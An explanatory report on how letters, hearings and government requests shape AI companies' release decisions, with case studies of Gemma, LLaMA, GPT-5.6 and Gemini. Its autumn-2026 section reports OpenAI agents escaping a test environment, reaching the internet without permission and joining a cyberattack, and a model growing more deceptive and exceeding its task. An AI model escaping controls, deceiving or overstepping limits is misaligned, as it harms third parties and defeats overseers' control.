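# Informal political pressure and its influence on AI release decisions

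## What counts as informal pressure on an AI release, and why do companies respond?

Informal political pressure on an AI company is an attempt by officials, legislators or the public to change the company's conduct without a binding legal command. It includes letters, hearings, phone calls and public outcry, and it can lead a company to withdraw, delay, restrict or alter a product that no law forbids. On 30 October 2025, for example, US senator Blackburn (2025) complained in a letter to Google's chief executive that Gemma, one of the company's language models, had invented criminal allegations about her. She had no power to order Google to remove the model, but the company announced the next day that it would remove Gemma from AI Studio, its tool for developers, VentureBeat reported.

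### What a company decides when it releases a model

A release decision is a company's choice of whether, when, where and to whom to offer an AI system, and with which features, safeguards and published documentation. Google's removal of Gemma from AI Studio was one such decision. A company can revise just one part of that choice, so pressure that doesn't stop a launch may still change it a good deal.

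The timing of a release is often linked to its audience. In June 2026 OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6, a new frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time), to 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026), and opened it to the public about two weeks later. In a staged release like this, a developer starts with a small group and widens access afterwards. Access can also vary by country. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, some of which reached the EU and the UK late or never.

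Features can differ by user. For example, Character.AI, whose chatbots play invented characters, said in Insurance Journal's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025) that it had built a separate version for under-18s. Safeguards are measures that limit what a deployed model will do, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers or monitoring accounts. The main documentation is the system card, in which a developer reports a model's abilities, safety tests and known risks. Outsiders may never learn of a change to a safeguard. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company made "many changes" during its talks with US officials before the wide release of GPT-5.6, but Fortune (2026) noted that he did not detail them.

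### The channels of pressure and the power behind them

Informal pressure from government is usually called jawboning. Lakier (2026), in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*, uses the term for officials' informal efforts to push others, mostly private companies, into steps that the officials cannot or would rather not compel. There is often an implied threat behind the request, and its credibility depends a lot on who is asking.

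A single legislator has little direct power over a company. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2017) concluded that only Congress and its committees can compel disclosure, and that a member acting without their authority can only ask for voluntary cooperation. A senator's letter still puts pressure on a company because the senator can publish it, reporters will write about it, and the senator votes on bills and may sit on the committee that oversees the industry.

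A hearing involves the committee itself, which can issue subpoenas, though Congress seldom goes to court or to prosecutors when someone defies one. A hearing also puts a named executive on the record. The day before Blackburn wrote to Google, she raised another of Gemma's fabrications with a Google vice-president at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing. That hearing was about the previous administration's alleged jawboning of social media companies (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*).

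Regulators have a stronger tool, the compulsory request for information. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's parent, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of their chatbots on children. It used its "6(b)" authority, which lets it conduct studies without a specific law enforcement purpose. The companies had to answer, but the orders did not tell them to change any product. A 6(b) order is therefore a formal demand for disclosure that puts informal pressure on release decisions. It carries weight because the FTC also brings enforcement cases. Insurance Journal noted that the resulting reports can take years.

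Pressure applied through a private call or meeting leaves the least trace. In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, not to expand access to Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* noted that the White House had no specific authority to block a deployment and that Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request. The White House's leverage came from its relationship with Anthropic, which was already poor. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime." GPT-5.6 also had a limited initial release, which two White House offices had requested, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Altman discussed the model with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, the day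 before the news came out, Axios reported.

Press and user outcry has no legal force, but it pressures companies by threatening their income from subscriptions, sales and advertising. It also prompts officials, who read the same stories, to act. After xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic and violent posts, for example, public anger led members of Congress to write to the company.

That last example comes from the Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*, which covers government influence more widely. The Initiative is a forum where technology companies, civil-society groups, investors and academics work on human rights. The brief sorts government interventions into five types: binding or "hard" governance, non-binding or "soft" governance, investment, procurement and use, and "diffuse and informal" interventions. It looks for each type at the infrastructure,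 model development and deployment stages of AI.

The "diffuse and informal" type covers both policies with other aims that affect AI anyway, such as energy policy, and less transparent actions aimed at AI, such as jawboning, commercial diplomacy and the movement of staff between government and industry. The Initiative's examples range well beyond product launches. Chinese officials pressed local companies to buy domestic AI chips. A Singaporean minister said that his country had no duty to enforce other states' export controls but that companies there should take them into account. Missouri's attorney general threatened to investigate AI companies over alleged political bias. For release decisions, the useful part of the category is the actions aimed at AI. Pressure from the press and users needs to be added, because the Initiative studies governments and so leaves it out.

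### Where informal pressure meets formal action

Formal action means a binding law, order, fine or court ruling. It differs from informal pressure in accountability as much as in force. *The JAWBONE Act* (Calvert, 2026) contrasts statutes that restrict speech, which are public and can be promptly challenged in court, with informal censorship, which Calvert considers "more nefarious". The Global Network Initiative reaches a similar view from human-rights law, under which a restriction on expression must rest on a public rule precise enough for people to follow. A phone call provides no such rule to challenge. American courts limit jawboning that suppresses speech, but a company has to be willing to sue.

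Voluntary commitments are one of several borderline forms of informal pressure. In 2023, the Biden administration obtained commitments from leading AI companies to test products before release and report their risks. The UK government secured an agreement that its AI Safety Institute could test models before launch. No company faced a fine for declining. The parties to such an arrangement may disagree about what it is. OpenAI said that it had received a green light for the wide release of GPT-5.6, but a White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that no company needs permission.

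Advisories are harder to classify, because an agency can write a threat into what looks like guidance. In Lakier's best example, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, published a notice in 1971 questioning whether radio stations that played songs glorifying drug use were serving the public interest. Some weeks later its staff gave broadcasters a list of 22 songs. Stations across the country dropped them without further action by the agency, and some dropped every record by certain artists. The notice did not ban any songs, but the chairman told a congressional hearing that he would probably vote to take away the licence of a station that played a song promoting drugs.

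An order issued after a company refuses a request is formal action, but it also changes how other companies interpret the next request. On 12 June 2026, the US government used an export control directive to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic suspended both models for all users a day later, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, described the directive as an implicit threat to the makers of all future frontier models and argued that a programme is voluntary "in name only" when the government punishes companies for refusing its requests.

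### Why a company complies with a request it could refuse

OpenAI received its own request less than two weeks after that directive. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the company presented its compliance as voluntary and said it was starting with a limited preview "at their request". The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI had Anthropic's treatment in mind. The timing makes that plausible but not certain, since Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. Either way, the threat of formal regulatory action was by then easy to picture. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* concluded that AI companies "need to keep the government happy", even under rules that the administration calls voluntary.

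Federal contracts also give officials leverage over AI companies. Whitford (2026) reported in May that the Trump administration was using these contracts to influence frontier developers. A July 2025 executive order had already tied eligibility for them to freedom from "top-down ideological bias", a standard that the Global Network Initiative notes is hard to define or demonstrate. A company that wants government business therefore has a reason to listen to officials even on matters outside the contract.

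Reputation matters most to businesses with a broad customer base. Lakier argues that these businesses can suffer badly when an official publicly links them with something unpopular or indecent. Employees and investors also respond to a company's reputation, though not always in the way officials want. Transformer reported that some Google employees were enraged when the company agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic was reportedly seeking $50 billion in new funding the week the White House's request about Mythos became public. An open quarrel with the government would have been awkward while it was raising money, but there is no public evidence that this affected what Anthropic did.

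Companies weigh these pressures against what they would lose by giving in, as Lakier's history shows. Radio stations gave in to the FCC at once because they lost almost nothing by dropping 22 songs, while losing a licence could have ruined them. In 1962, President Kennedy made steel companies hold down their prices by threatening them with antitrust investigations and the loss of Pentagon contracts. They complied at first, but prices were so central to their business that they decided to take the risk, and all of them had raised prices again in less than a year.

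The comparison fits in one line. A company that cares only about its own costs should comply when

**C < Δp × F + R**

where *C* is the cost of the change, *Δp* is the amount by which refusal raises the chance of formal action, *F* is what formal action would cost the company, and *R* is the reputational loss that it avoids by complying.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a senator asks a company to take a chatbot off one of its websites. Suspending it would cost $500,000 a week, and the company expects the controversy to last four weeks, so *C* is $2 million. The company believes that refusing would raise the chance of formal action from 3% to 8%, so *Δp* is 0.05. Formal action would cost it $60 million, and complying would avoid $1 million in reputational damage. The right-hand side is therefore 0.05 × $60 million + $1 million = $4 million. This exceeds *C*, so the company suspends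 the chatbot.

If the senator instead asked for the model's permanent withdrawal from every product, at a cost of $40 million, and everything else stayed the same, the company would refuse. It would agree only if it thought refusing raised the chance of formal action by more than 65 percentage points. A company in this position will first offer the cheapest step that relieves most of the pressure. Reversible steps are especially attractive, because the company pays only while they last and can still make the expensive change later if the threat turns out to be real. Google's step fits this pattern, since programmers could still reach Gemma through its API, the interface that lets other software use a model.

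The reason companies accept delays is less obvious. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told Axios (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, 2026) that companies have "extremely strong commercial incentives to launch fast", which makes each lost week expensive. A short delay can still make commercial sense if the alternative is a long one. According to The Information, Altman told staff that the limited preview was the best way to get GPT-5.6 widely released as soon as possible, and he made clear to the government that OpenAI did not want such previews to become the long-term approach.

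The inequality is a simplification. It treats each request as a single event, but a company may refuse an easy change because it fears inviting more demands. Companies also do not publish their estimates of *Δp*. A company's size probably affects its response too. Lakier finds that large social media platforms turned down many of the Biden administration's requests about medical misinformation during the pandemic, whereas the booksellers and cinemas of the 1950s almost always gave in to the police. She suggests that the platforms' size and power may explain the difference.

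Companies may also respond because officials persuade them. Officials sometimes know things that a company does not, about a security risk for example, and Lakier counts these warnings among the benefits of informal contact. A company that learns from an official's letter that its product is faulty may fix it because it wants a working product, without considering regulators. Outside observers cannot tell this apart from giving in to pressure.

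## How can we tell whether pressure caused a change?

Pressure caused a change if the company would not have made it without the pressure, or would have made it later or in a different form. Nobody can observe what the company would otherwise have done, so outsiders have to infer it from the order of events, the company's own explanation, other possible causes, and the behaviour of companies that faced no pressure.

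### Four tests and a scale

The order of events can rule out pressure as the cause of a change, but it can't show that pressure was the cause. A company cannot have responded to a letter that arrived after it made its decision. But outsiders usually know only when the company announced the change, and it may have made the decision weeks earlier. Companies also act in anticipation of pressure. One that expects a hostile hearing may fix its product the week before, so the change seems to come before the pressure.

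The company's explanation is the most direct evidence of its motive, but the company has an interest in how people see the change. It will often prefer to present a forced change as a free choice, since this looks responsible and does not invite more demands. But a company can also benefit from saying it was pressured. When OpenAI said it had limited GPT-5.6 to a preview at the government's request, customers who disliked the wait could blame officials.

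Lawsuits, competition, cost and internal tests can all lead to the same change as a senator's letter. A company that bereaved parents are suing has a legal reason to add a safeguard, and one that is short of computing capacity has a financial reason to postpone a launch. Political pressure is easier to separate from these causes when the request was specific. If officials asked for one unusual feature and the company added exactly that feature, coincidence is much less likely than if it announced a general improvement in safety.

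The best test in principle is to compare the company with others. If rivals that nobody pressed make the same change in the same month, the more likely cause is something they all share, such as a new technique. The test works poorly for frontier AI because there are few developers, and the others take pressure on one as a warning. OpenAI had watched the government act against Anthropic in June 2026, so it was already under some pressure before it received its own request.

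These tests support a scale with three grades:

1. *Stated cause.* The company says that it made the change because of the pressure. The staged release of GPT-5.6 belongs here.
2. *Inferred cause.* The company gives another reason or none, but the change came soon after the pressure and matches it in detail, and no rival cause explains it as well.
3. *Coincidence in time.* The change came during or soon after a period of pressure, and nothing else connects the two.

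The grades measure how good the evidence is, not how much the pressure mattered, so a change given the lowest grade may still have followed a phone call that nobody reported.

### The cases that nobody hears about

Even judging every known case correctly would give a distorted picture, because those cases are not a representative sample. News outlets report when a company withdraws a product after a senator's complaint, but usually not when a company ignores a letter. A company that complies privately has good reason to keep quiet.

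Suppose officials make 100 requests. Companies ignore 70, comply publicly with 10 and comply privately with 20. Reporters cover nine of the public successes, three of the ignored requests and none of the private successes. A researcher who relies on press reports will find 12 cases, nine of them successful, and conclude that pressure works 75% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. The researcher will also miss 21 of the 30 changes that pressure caused. Researchers who rely on published cases can therefore overestimate how often pressure succeeds and underestimate how many changes it causes.

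Researchers can list all company decisions, whether or not anyone complained beforehand, and check whether the decisions cluster after periods of pressure.

### What a study of social media found

Marchal and colleagues (2024) did this for Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. They took their list of decisions from the Platform Governance Archive, which tracks changes to the companies' public rules. Between early 2007 and early 2021 it recorded 252 substantial changes to terms of service, privacy policies and community guidelines: 126 at Facebook, 90 at Twitter and 36 at YouTube. (For YouTube the study left out community guidelines.)

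To measure pressure, they collected articles published between 2005 and the start of 2021 by 26 influential English-language news outlets. They removed irrelevant articles and kept only those that mentioned one of the platforms in the headline, which left 19,560. A language model then classified each article as critical of the platform or not, with about 80% accuracy. It labeled 34% of the articles critical, most of them about Facebook.

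The researchers analysed these data with a recurrent-event survival model. Survival models come from medicine, where they estimate how soon an event such as a relapse will occur. In this study the event is a change in a platform's policy, and the clock restarts after each one. The researchers assumed that criticism accumulates until each change relieves the pressure and resets the count to zero. They also lagged their measures by a week, since companies need time to react.

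The main result is a hazard ratio of 1.06 for negative coverage. This means that each extra unit of accumulated criticism goes with a 6% higher rate of policy change. The effect compounds:

**rate of change = baseline rate × 1.06ᴺ**

where *N* is the number of units since the last change. Ten units would raise the rate by about 79%, if everything else stayed the same. The other factors in the model all pointed the opposite way:

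| Factor | Hazard ratio | Rate of policy change |
|---|---|---|
| Negative coverage | 1.06 | 6% higher |
| Total news coverage | 0.98 | 2% lower |
| Non-negative coverage | 0.97 | 3% lower |
| Articles mentioning regulatory action against the platform | 0.87 | 13% lower |
| Recent policy change by a competitor | 0.68 | 32% lower |

The researchers expected the effect of criticism to depend on a company's financial performance, but it did not vary significantly with quarterly net income. They also expected criticism of a platform's policies and strategy to have more effect than other criticism, but its hazard ratio of 1.05 was not significantly different from that of negative coverage in general. The effect was strongest in the first three months after a policy change and lasted until about week 32. It then turned negative, though the estimates became less certain.

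New rules might themselves attract criticism, so the researchers tested whether policy changes affected negative coverage one to four weeks later and found no significant effect. They do not claim to have shown causation, because the study is observational. Government pressure could account for part of the link between negative coverage and policy changes, since a scandal can bring critical articles and angry calls from officials in the same week. The model controls for regulatory pressure only by counting articles that mention regulatory action, so it does not account for private calls.

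For the same reason, the hazard ratio of 0.87 is weak evidence that regulators slow companies down. Companies may put off new rules until they know what a regulator will demand. Several of the factors are also running counts of articles about the same platforms. These counts tend to rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

The study also covers only the timing of the policy changes, not what they said. This matters because Facebook changed its rules about once every six weeks on average. If those changes had fallen at random, any four-week period would have had roughly an even chance of containing one. A critic who published an article and then waited a month would often have seen a policy change unrelated to the article.

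The findings concern social media rules before 2021, not AI releases. Rewriting a page of rules usually costs much less than delaying a frontier model, so companies may give in more easily over rules. There seems to be no comparable study of AI companies. GovAI's data on 375 releases could form part of such a study, because a list of releases includes those that nobody protested. It would be harder to compile a dated record of the pressure, including letters that companies ignored and calls that they never disclosed.

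### OpenAI's training pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

Without such a study, AI cases have to be judged one at a time, and those of autumn 2026 are especially hard to judge because so many possible causes were present at once. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent it was testing had got onto the internet without permission five days earlier, and said it was pausing the training of its most advanced models. This was its second pause in less than three months (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). The first lasted two weeks and followed a July incident in which thousands of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company.

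OpenAI attributed the September pause to the new incident, which it said had "exposed a gap in our controls over network restrictions". It said it would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming (deliberately trying to break its own defences). It had given similar reasons for the summer pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's risk framework.

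The order of events fits this explanation, but the idea of a pause came before the September incident. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, recounts that by 11 September Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. Warnings from former researchers had gone viral by then, and employees had resigned. OpenAI was also short of computing capacity, and demand for Astra was so heavy that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A training pause may free some capacity for customers, which would make it a smaller sacrifice than it looks.

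*“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, described sceptical online commenters who wondered in August whether labs would start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. It is hard to tell from outside whether a lab stopped a run over safety or because it was going badly. Liu also noted that OpenAI's revenue growth had disappointed investors and that its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion in a quarter.

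Political pressure is plausible too. Some of the incidents OpenAI disclosed affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and Altman addressed the UN Security Council in the week of the second pause. But the incidents gave officials a reason to be angry and OpenAI a reason to stop, so the pause would have followed the anger even if OpenAI had ignored it. A comparison can't settle the matter, because it would need a company that had similar incidents but faced no pressure over them. The only evidence that political pressure caused the pause is the timing. OpenAI's own account has more support, because both pauses followed serious incidents and the conditions for ending the second concerned a specific technical fault.

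On 28 September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) described this as a delay. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) said that OpenAI was scrapping the release but would use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. Both descriptions can be accurate if OpenAI dropped that version but kept developing its base model.

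It gave its own testing as the reason. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, but also more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do.

The timing makes a political explanation plausible, since AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. AP connected the decision with new pressure on companies to answer for misuse of their models, but did not report that any official had asked for a delay. Jackson called the decision "seemingly unilateral". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the White House's terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Holding back a model fits the call for companies to police themselves, but not the call to press ahead.

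Jackson expected critics to dismiss the decision as a publicity stunt for investors. But it came just before OpenAI's annual developer conference, some users were promising to switch to Anthropic, and investors already seemed to be reacting badly to talk of safety problems, so a stunt would have been expensive. Only timing links the decision to political pressure, as before, and internal testing is the better-supported cause. Pressure could still have affected OpenAI's standard for release. After a summer of embarrassing incidents, a company might reject a model it would have released a year earlier, even if nobody asked it to.

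### What Anthropic delayed in November

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the company's own slowdown on 30 November, but news reports differed on what was delayed. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported a delay of at least six weeks in training. CyberScoop (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported a six-week delay to a release. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a pause in the general release of new models.

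Anthropic delayed training and release separately. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei writes that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

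The release pause applied to other models. Amodei wrote, in a passage quoted by CyberScoop, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. These are smaller automated systems that check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. The pause had delayed some launches, and he set no date for ending it. Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing. Only the pause in general release is strictly a release decision, though the training delay will probably push back a later release too.

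Amodei's general explanation was that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard of safety. He said that no safety or security incident had prompted the training delay, which distinguishes it from OpenAI's pauses. His statement did not rule out political pressure, and there was plenty of it. The announcement came less than a month after midterm elections in which, as CyberScoop noted, many voters had turned against AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority for a Democratic majority. Anthropic had also become a listed company 11 days before the announcement, after raising $81 billion, so it had new shareholders to consider.

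The order of events is little help, because Amodei wrote only that Anthropic had made these decisions "recently", which could mean before the vote. The same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calls for mandatory testing and for a law that could block the training or deployment of models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities. This makes fear of regulation a less likely motive but doesn't rule it out, because a company can benefit from a law that resembles what it already does.

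Amodei argues that responsible practices spread through the industry by "market-like forces", because job candidates, and sometimes customers and the media, prefer companies that adopt them. By his account, Anthropic expects its reputation for safety to bring rewards. That motive doesn't depend on politicians, and it existed long before the elections. The training delay and the release pause are linked to political pressure only by their timing.

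## What have legislators' letters and hearings changed?

A company's decision is easier to link to a legislator's letter than to the general political pressure of autumn 2026, because a letter has a date, named senders and usually a list of demands that outsiders can compare with what the company did. The four main letters discussed here went to Google, Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind between 2023 and 2025. Two probably caused a change, and in both cases the senders got much less than they had asked for.

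### Google's removal of Gemma

The Gemma case began at the Senate Commerce Committee hearing of 29 October 2025. Senator Blackburn told Markham Erickson, a Google vice-president, that Gemma had generated a false claim that the conservative activist Robby Starbuck had been accused of child rape. It had also generated a claim that she publicly defended him, and made-up news articles to support the story. Erickson replied that language models are known to "hallucinate" (present invented things as facts) and that Google was working hard to reduce the problem. "Shut it down," Blackburn told him, according to a press release from her office, *Blackburn Eviscerates Meta for Lobbying Against Kids Online Safety Act* (2025).

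The next day she wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about a false story Gemma had generated when asked "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?" In the story, a nonexistent state trooper made such an accusation during a 1987 election campaign, and the response included fake links to news articles. Blackburn pointed out that even the year was wrong, since the campaign took place in 1998. She gave Google until 6 November to explain the error, describe the tests and filters that had failed, and say how it would remove the false material and prevent more of it. She also demanded that Google explain what it was doing to counter political bias, and repeated that it should shut Gemma down until it could control the model.

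*Senate Republican demands Google shut down AI model over false rape allegation* (Miller, 2025) first reported the letter, for Fox News, on Friday 31 October. Late that day, Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio. Ars Technica noted that the two events were only hours apart and that the removal appeared to be tied to the letter (report carried in Slashdot's *Google Removes Gemma Models From AI Studio After GOP Senator's Complaint*, 2025).

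Google gave a different reason for removing Gemma from AI Studio. It said it had seen reports of non-developers asking the model factual questions there, a use it had never intended. According to Engadget's *Google removes AI model after it allegedly accused a senator*, AI Studio already required users to declare that they were developers. Gemma remained available through the API.

On the attribution scale, this is an inferred cause. Google's announcement did not mention the senator, but its explanation fits her complaint, and her letter may well have been among the "reports" Google meant. The main rival cause is a defamation suit that a conservative activist had already filed against Google, which Fox News noted alongside Miller's story. The suit was a good reason to restrict a model that invents crimes, but it doesn't explain why Google acted within hours of the letter's publication. The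 hearing and the letter came so close together that nobody can separate their effects.

Blackburn was not satisfied with Google's reply, which by her account was that all large language models hallucinate and that removing Gemma from AI Studio sufficiently reduced the risk. If her account is accurate, Google presented the removal as an answer to her complaint, which strengthens the case that she caused it. In a follow-up letter, quoted in the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), she objected that developers had already built the same model into hundreds of applications. She was right that the removal could not affect these copies, because Google publishes Gemma's weights for anyone to download and cannot recall them.

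She also reported that Gemini, Google's flagship model, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question, and concluded that Google knew how to prevent the problem. This comparison is weaker evidence, because one good answer doesn't show how often Gemini makes false claims about other people, and a safeguard that works in a finished consumer product may not work in a model that developers can modify.

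Gemma returned to AI Studio in a new version five months later. Google's launch announcement, *Gemma 4*, invited readers to "get instant access" to the two largest versions there, and 9to5Google's *Google announces open Gemma 4 model with Apache 2.0 license* confirmed on 2 April 2026 that they were available. The invitation seems inconsistent with Google's earlier worry about the wrong people using Gemma in AI Studio.

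Google reported that the new models were better at mathematics, planning and following instructions. It gave no figure in the announcement for false claims about real people, so the launch is not evidence that such claims had become rarer. Testers could check by asking the old and new models the same questions about hundreds of real people and counting the invented accusations. They would need to ask each question several times, because a model's answers can vary.

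### Meta's open models

On 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta about its language model LLaMA (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023). As chair and senior minority member of the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, they had more formal standing than a senator writing alone. Meta had offered LLaMA to approved researchers that February, but within days the full model had appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could download it.

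The senators complained that Meta had apparently done little to stop LLaMA from helping with crimes. ChatGPT refused to write a note in which the sender pretended to be someone's son in need of money, but LLaMA wrote it. The senators gave Meta nine days to answer nine questions, including whether it had assessed the risk of a leak, had since changed its plans for sharing models, and had considered offering access through an API instead.

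The legislators did not ask Meta to stop releasing open models, and they acknowledged that such models help outsiders find flaws and keep a few companies from dominating AI. The closest they came to a regulatory threat was reminding Meta that it was under an FTC consent decree, a binding settlement with the regulator.

Experts quoted in VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, declined to comment on it but reaffirmed the company's "commitment to an open science-based approach to AI". In July 2023 Meta released its next model, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download, including most businesses. This made it more open than LLaMA, the model the senators had criticised, which had officially been for researchers only.

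The senators had complained about how little Meta published on its safety testing of LLaMA, and Meta published much more for Llama 2. But the letter came only six weeks before the release, when most of the testing was probably already under way, so only the timing links the letter to the fuller documentation. Meta did not move toward the senators' position on openness, their main concern.

Meta likely resisted the senators' pressure because, like the steel companies that defied Kennedy over prices, it was protecting something central to its business. The senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success. Their request for information also did little to make formal action more likely.

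### OpenAI's safety promises

On 22 July 2024, senators Schatz, Luján, Welch, Warner and King sent Sam Altman a letter with twelve questions to answer by 13 August (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They wrote in response to news stories, citing reports by the New York Times, Vox and the Washington Post about OpenAI's treatment of staff, its security and its safety testing.

Several questions were about promises OpenAI had already made. The senators asked whether it would honour its pledge to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research. They also asked it to confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, which barred former employees from criticising the company. Other questions were about release decisions. The senators asked whether OpenAI let independent experts test its systems before release, and whether it would give US government agencies its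 next foundation model (a large general-purpose model) to test before deployment.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its 20% computing pledge "over multiple years" and would not enforce the non-disparagement agreements, except in specific cases, according to NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*. OpenAI had already made both promises. It had told former employees in May that it would not enforce the agreements, after Vox reported on them. The computing pledge dated from 2023, and spreading it over an unspecified number of years made it hard to say when OpenAI had broken it. The senators got both promises in writing, which is useful if they later want to hold the company to them, but this was not a change in conduct.

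On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute announced an agreement that gave it access to OpenAI's major new models before and after their public release. This closely matches the government testing that the senators had asked for five weeks earlier. However, the senators had written only to OpenAI, and Anthropic signed the same kind of agreement at the same time. The timing was probably a coincidence, and both agreements more likely resulted from something the companies shared, such as the institute's own efforts to win their cooperation.

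Other legislators also wrote to OpenAI that summer. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked about its whistleblower protections to learn "whether federal intervention may be necessary", as The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI's safety record* (2024) reported. Senator Chuck Grassley raised the concern that OpenAI's employment agreements might stop staff from taking their worries to regulators. Even if congressional pressure influenced the company, it would be hard to attribute that influence to any one letter.

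### Google DeepMind's late safety report

British parliamentarians had a narrower complaint about Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory. Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, promising to report publicly on its models' abilities and risks and to disclose whether governments and other outsiders were involved in testing. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report.

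Google's head of product for Gemini said in early April that the release was "experimental" and that documentation would follow a full launch. But TIME reported that the company had already offered the model to all of its free users. Google published a short model card (its name for a system card) on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and added 17 pages of test details on 28 April. Those pages mentioned outside testers without naming them.

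On 29 August, 60 parliamentarians accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" in *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They demanded that Google treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, publish a timeline for the safety reports on all future models, and state for each release which outside bodies had tested it and when. The signatories came from several legislatures and wrote as individuals, so they had no power to compel an answer. The threat of new law was also weak, because the British government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI.

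Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body. It also gave TIME details it had previously withheld. It named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as outside testers, and said it had shared the model with the institute only after the release, so the institute could not have influenced the decision to launch.

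This disclosure met part of the third demand, and its grade is "inferred cause." Google had not answered an earlier press question about government testing but answered when TIME was preparing to publish the letter. The reporter's question probably did as much to prompt the disclosure as the signatures did.

Google's later practice also improved, but there is less reason to credit the letter. The Stack's *Google releases Gemini 3, launches Antigravity platform* linked to the model's detailed safety report on launch day in November 2025. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind said the card contained more essential information than earlier ones. For Gemini 3, publishing on launch day achieved the purpose of the second demand, but it did not commit Google to doing the same next time.

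Disclosure about outside testing improved less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) summarised what outsiders had found about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but identified them only as "third party evaluator(s)". In December, a separate post by Google DeepMind (2025) again named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, this time among the testers of models including Gemini 3.

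Two other causes could explain the faster reports. Journalists had been criticising Google since April, when Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, described the omission as an apparent violation of its promises. The European Union's AI Act also began imposing duties on the makers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August, four weeks before the letter, so Google was already documenting new models while it was under press criticism and about to face the EU rules. The launch-day report for Gemini 3 came after the letter, but that timing doesn't show that the letter caused it.

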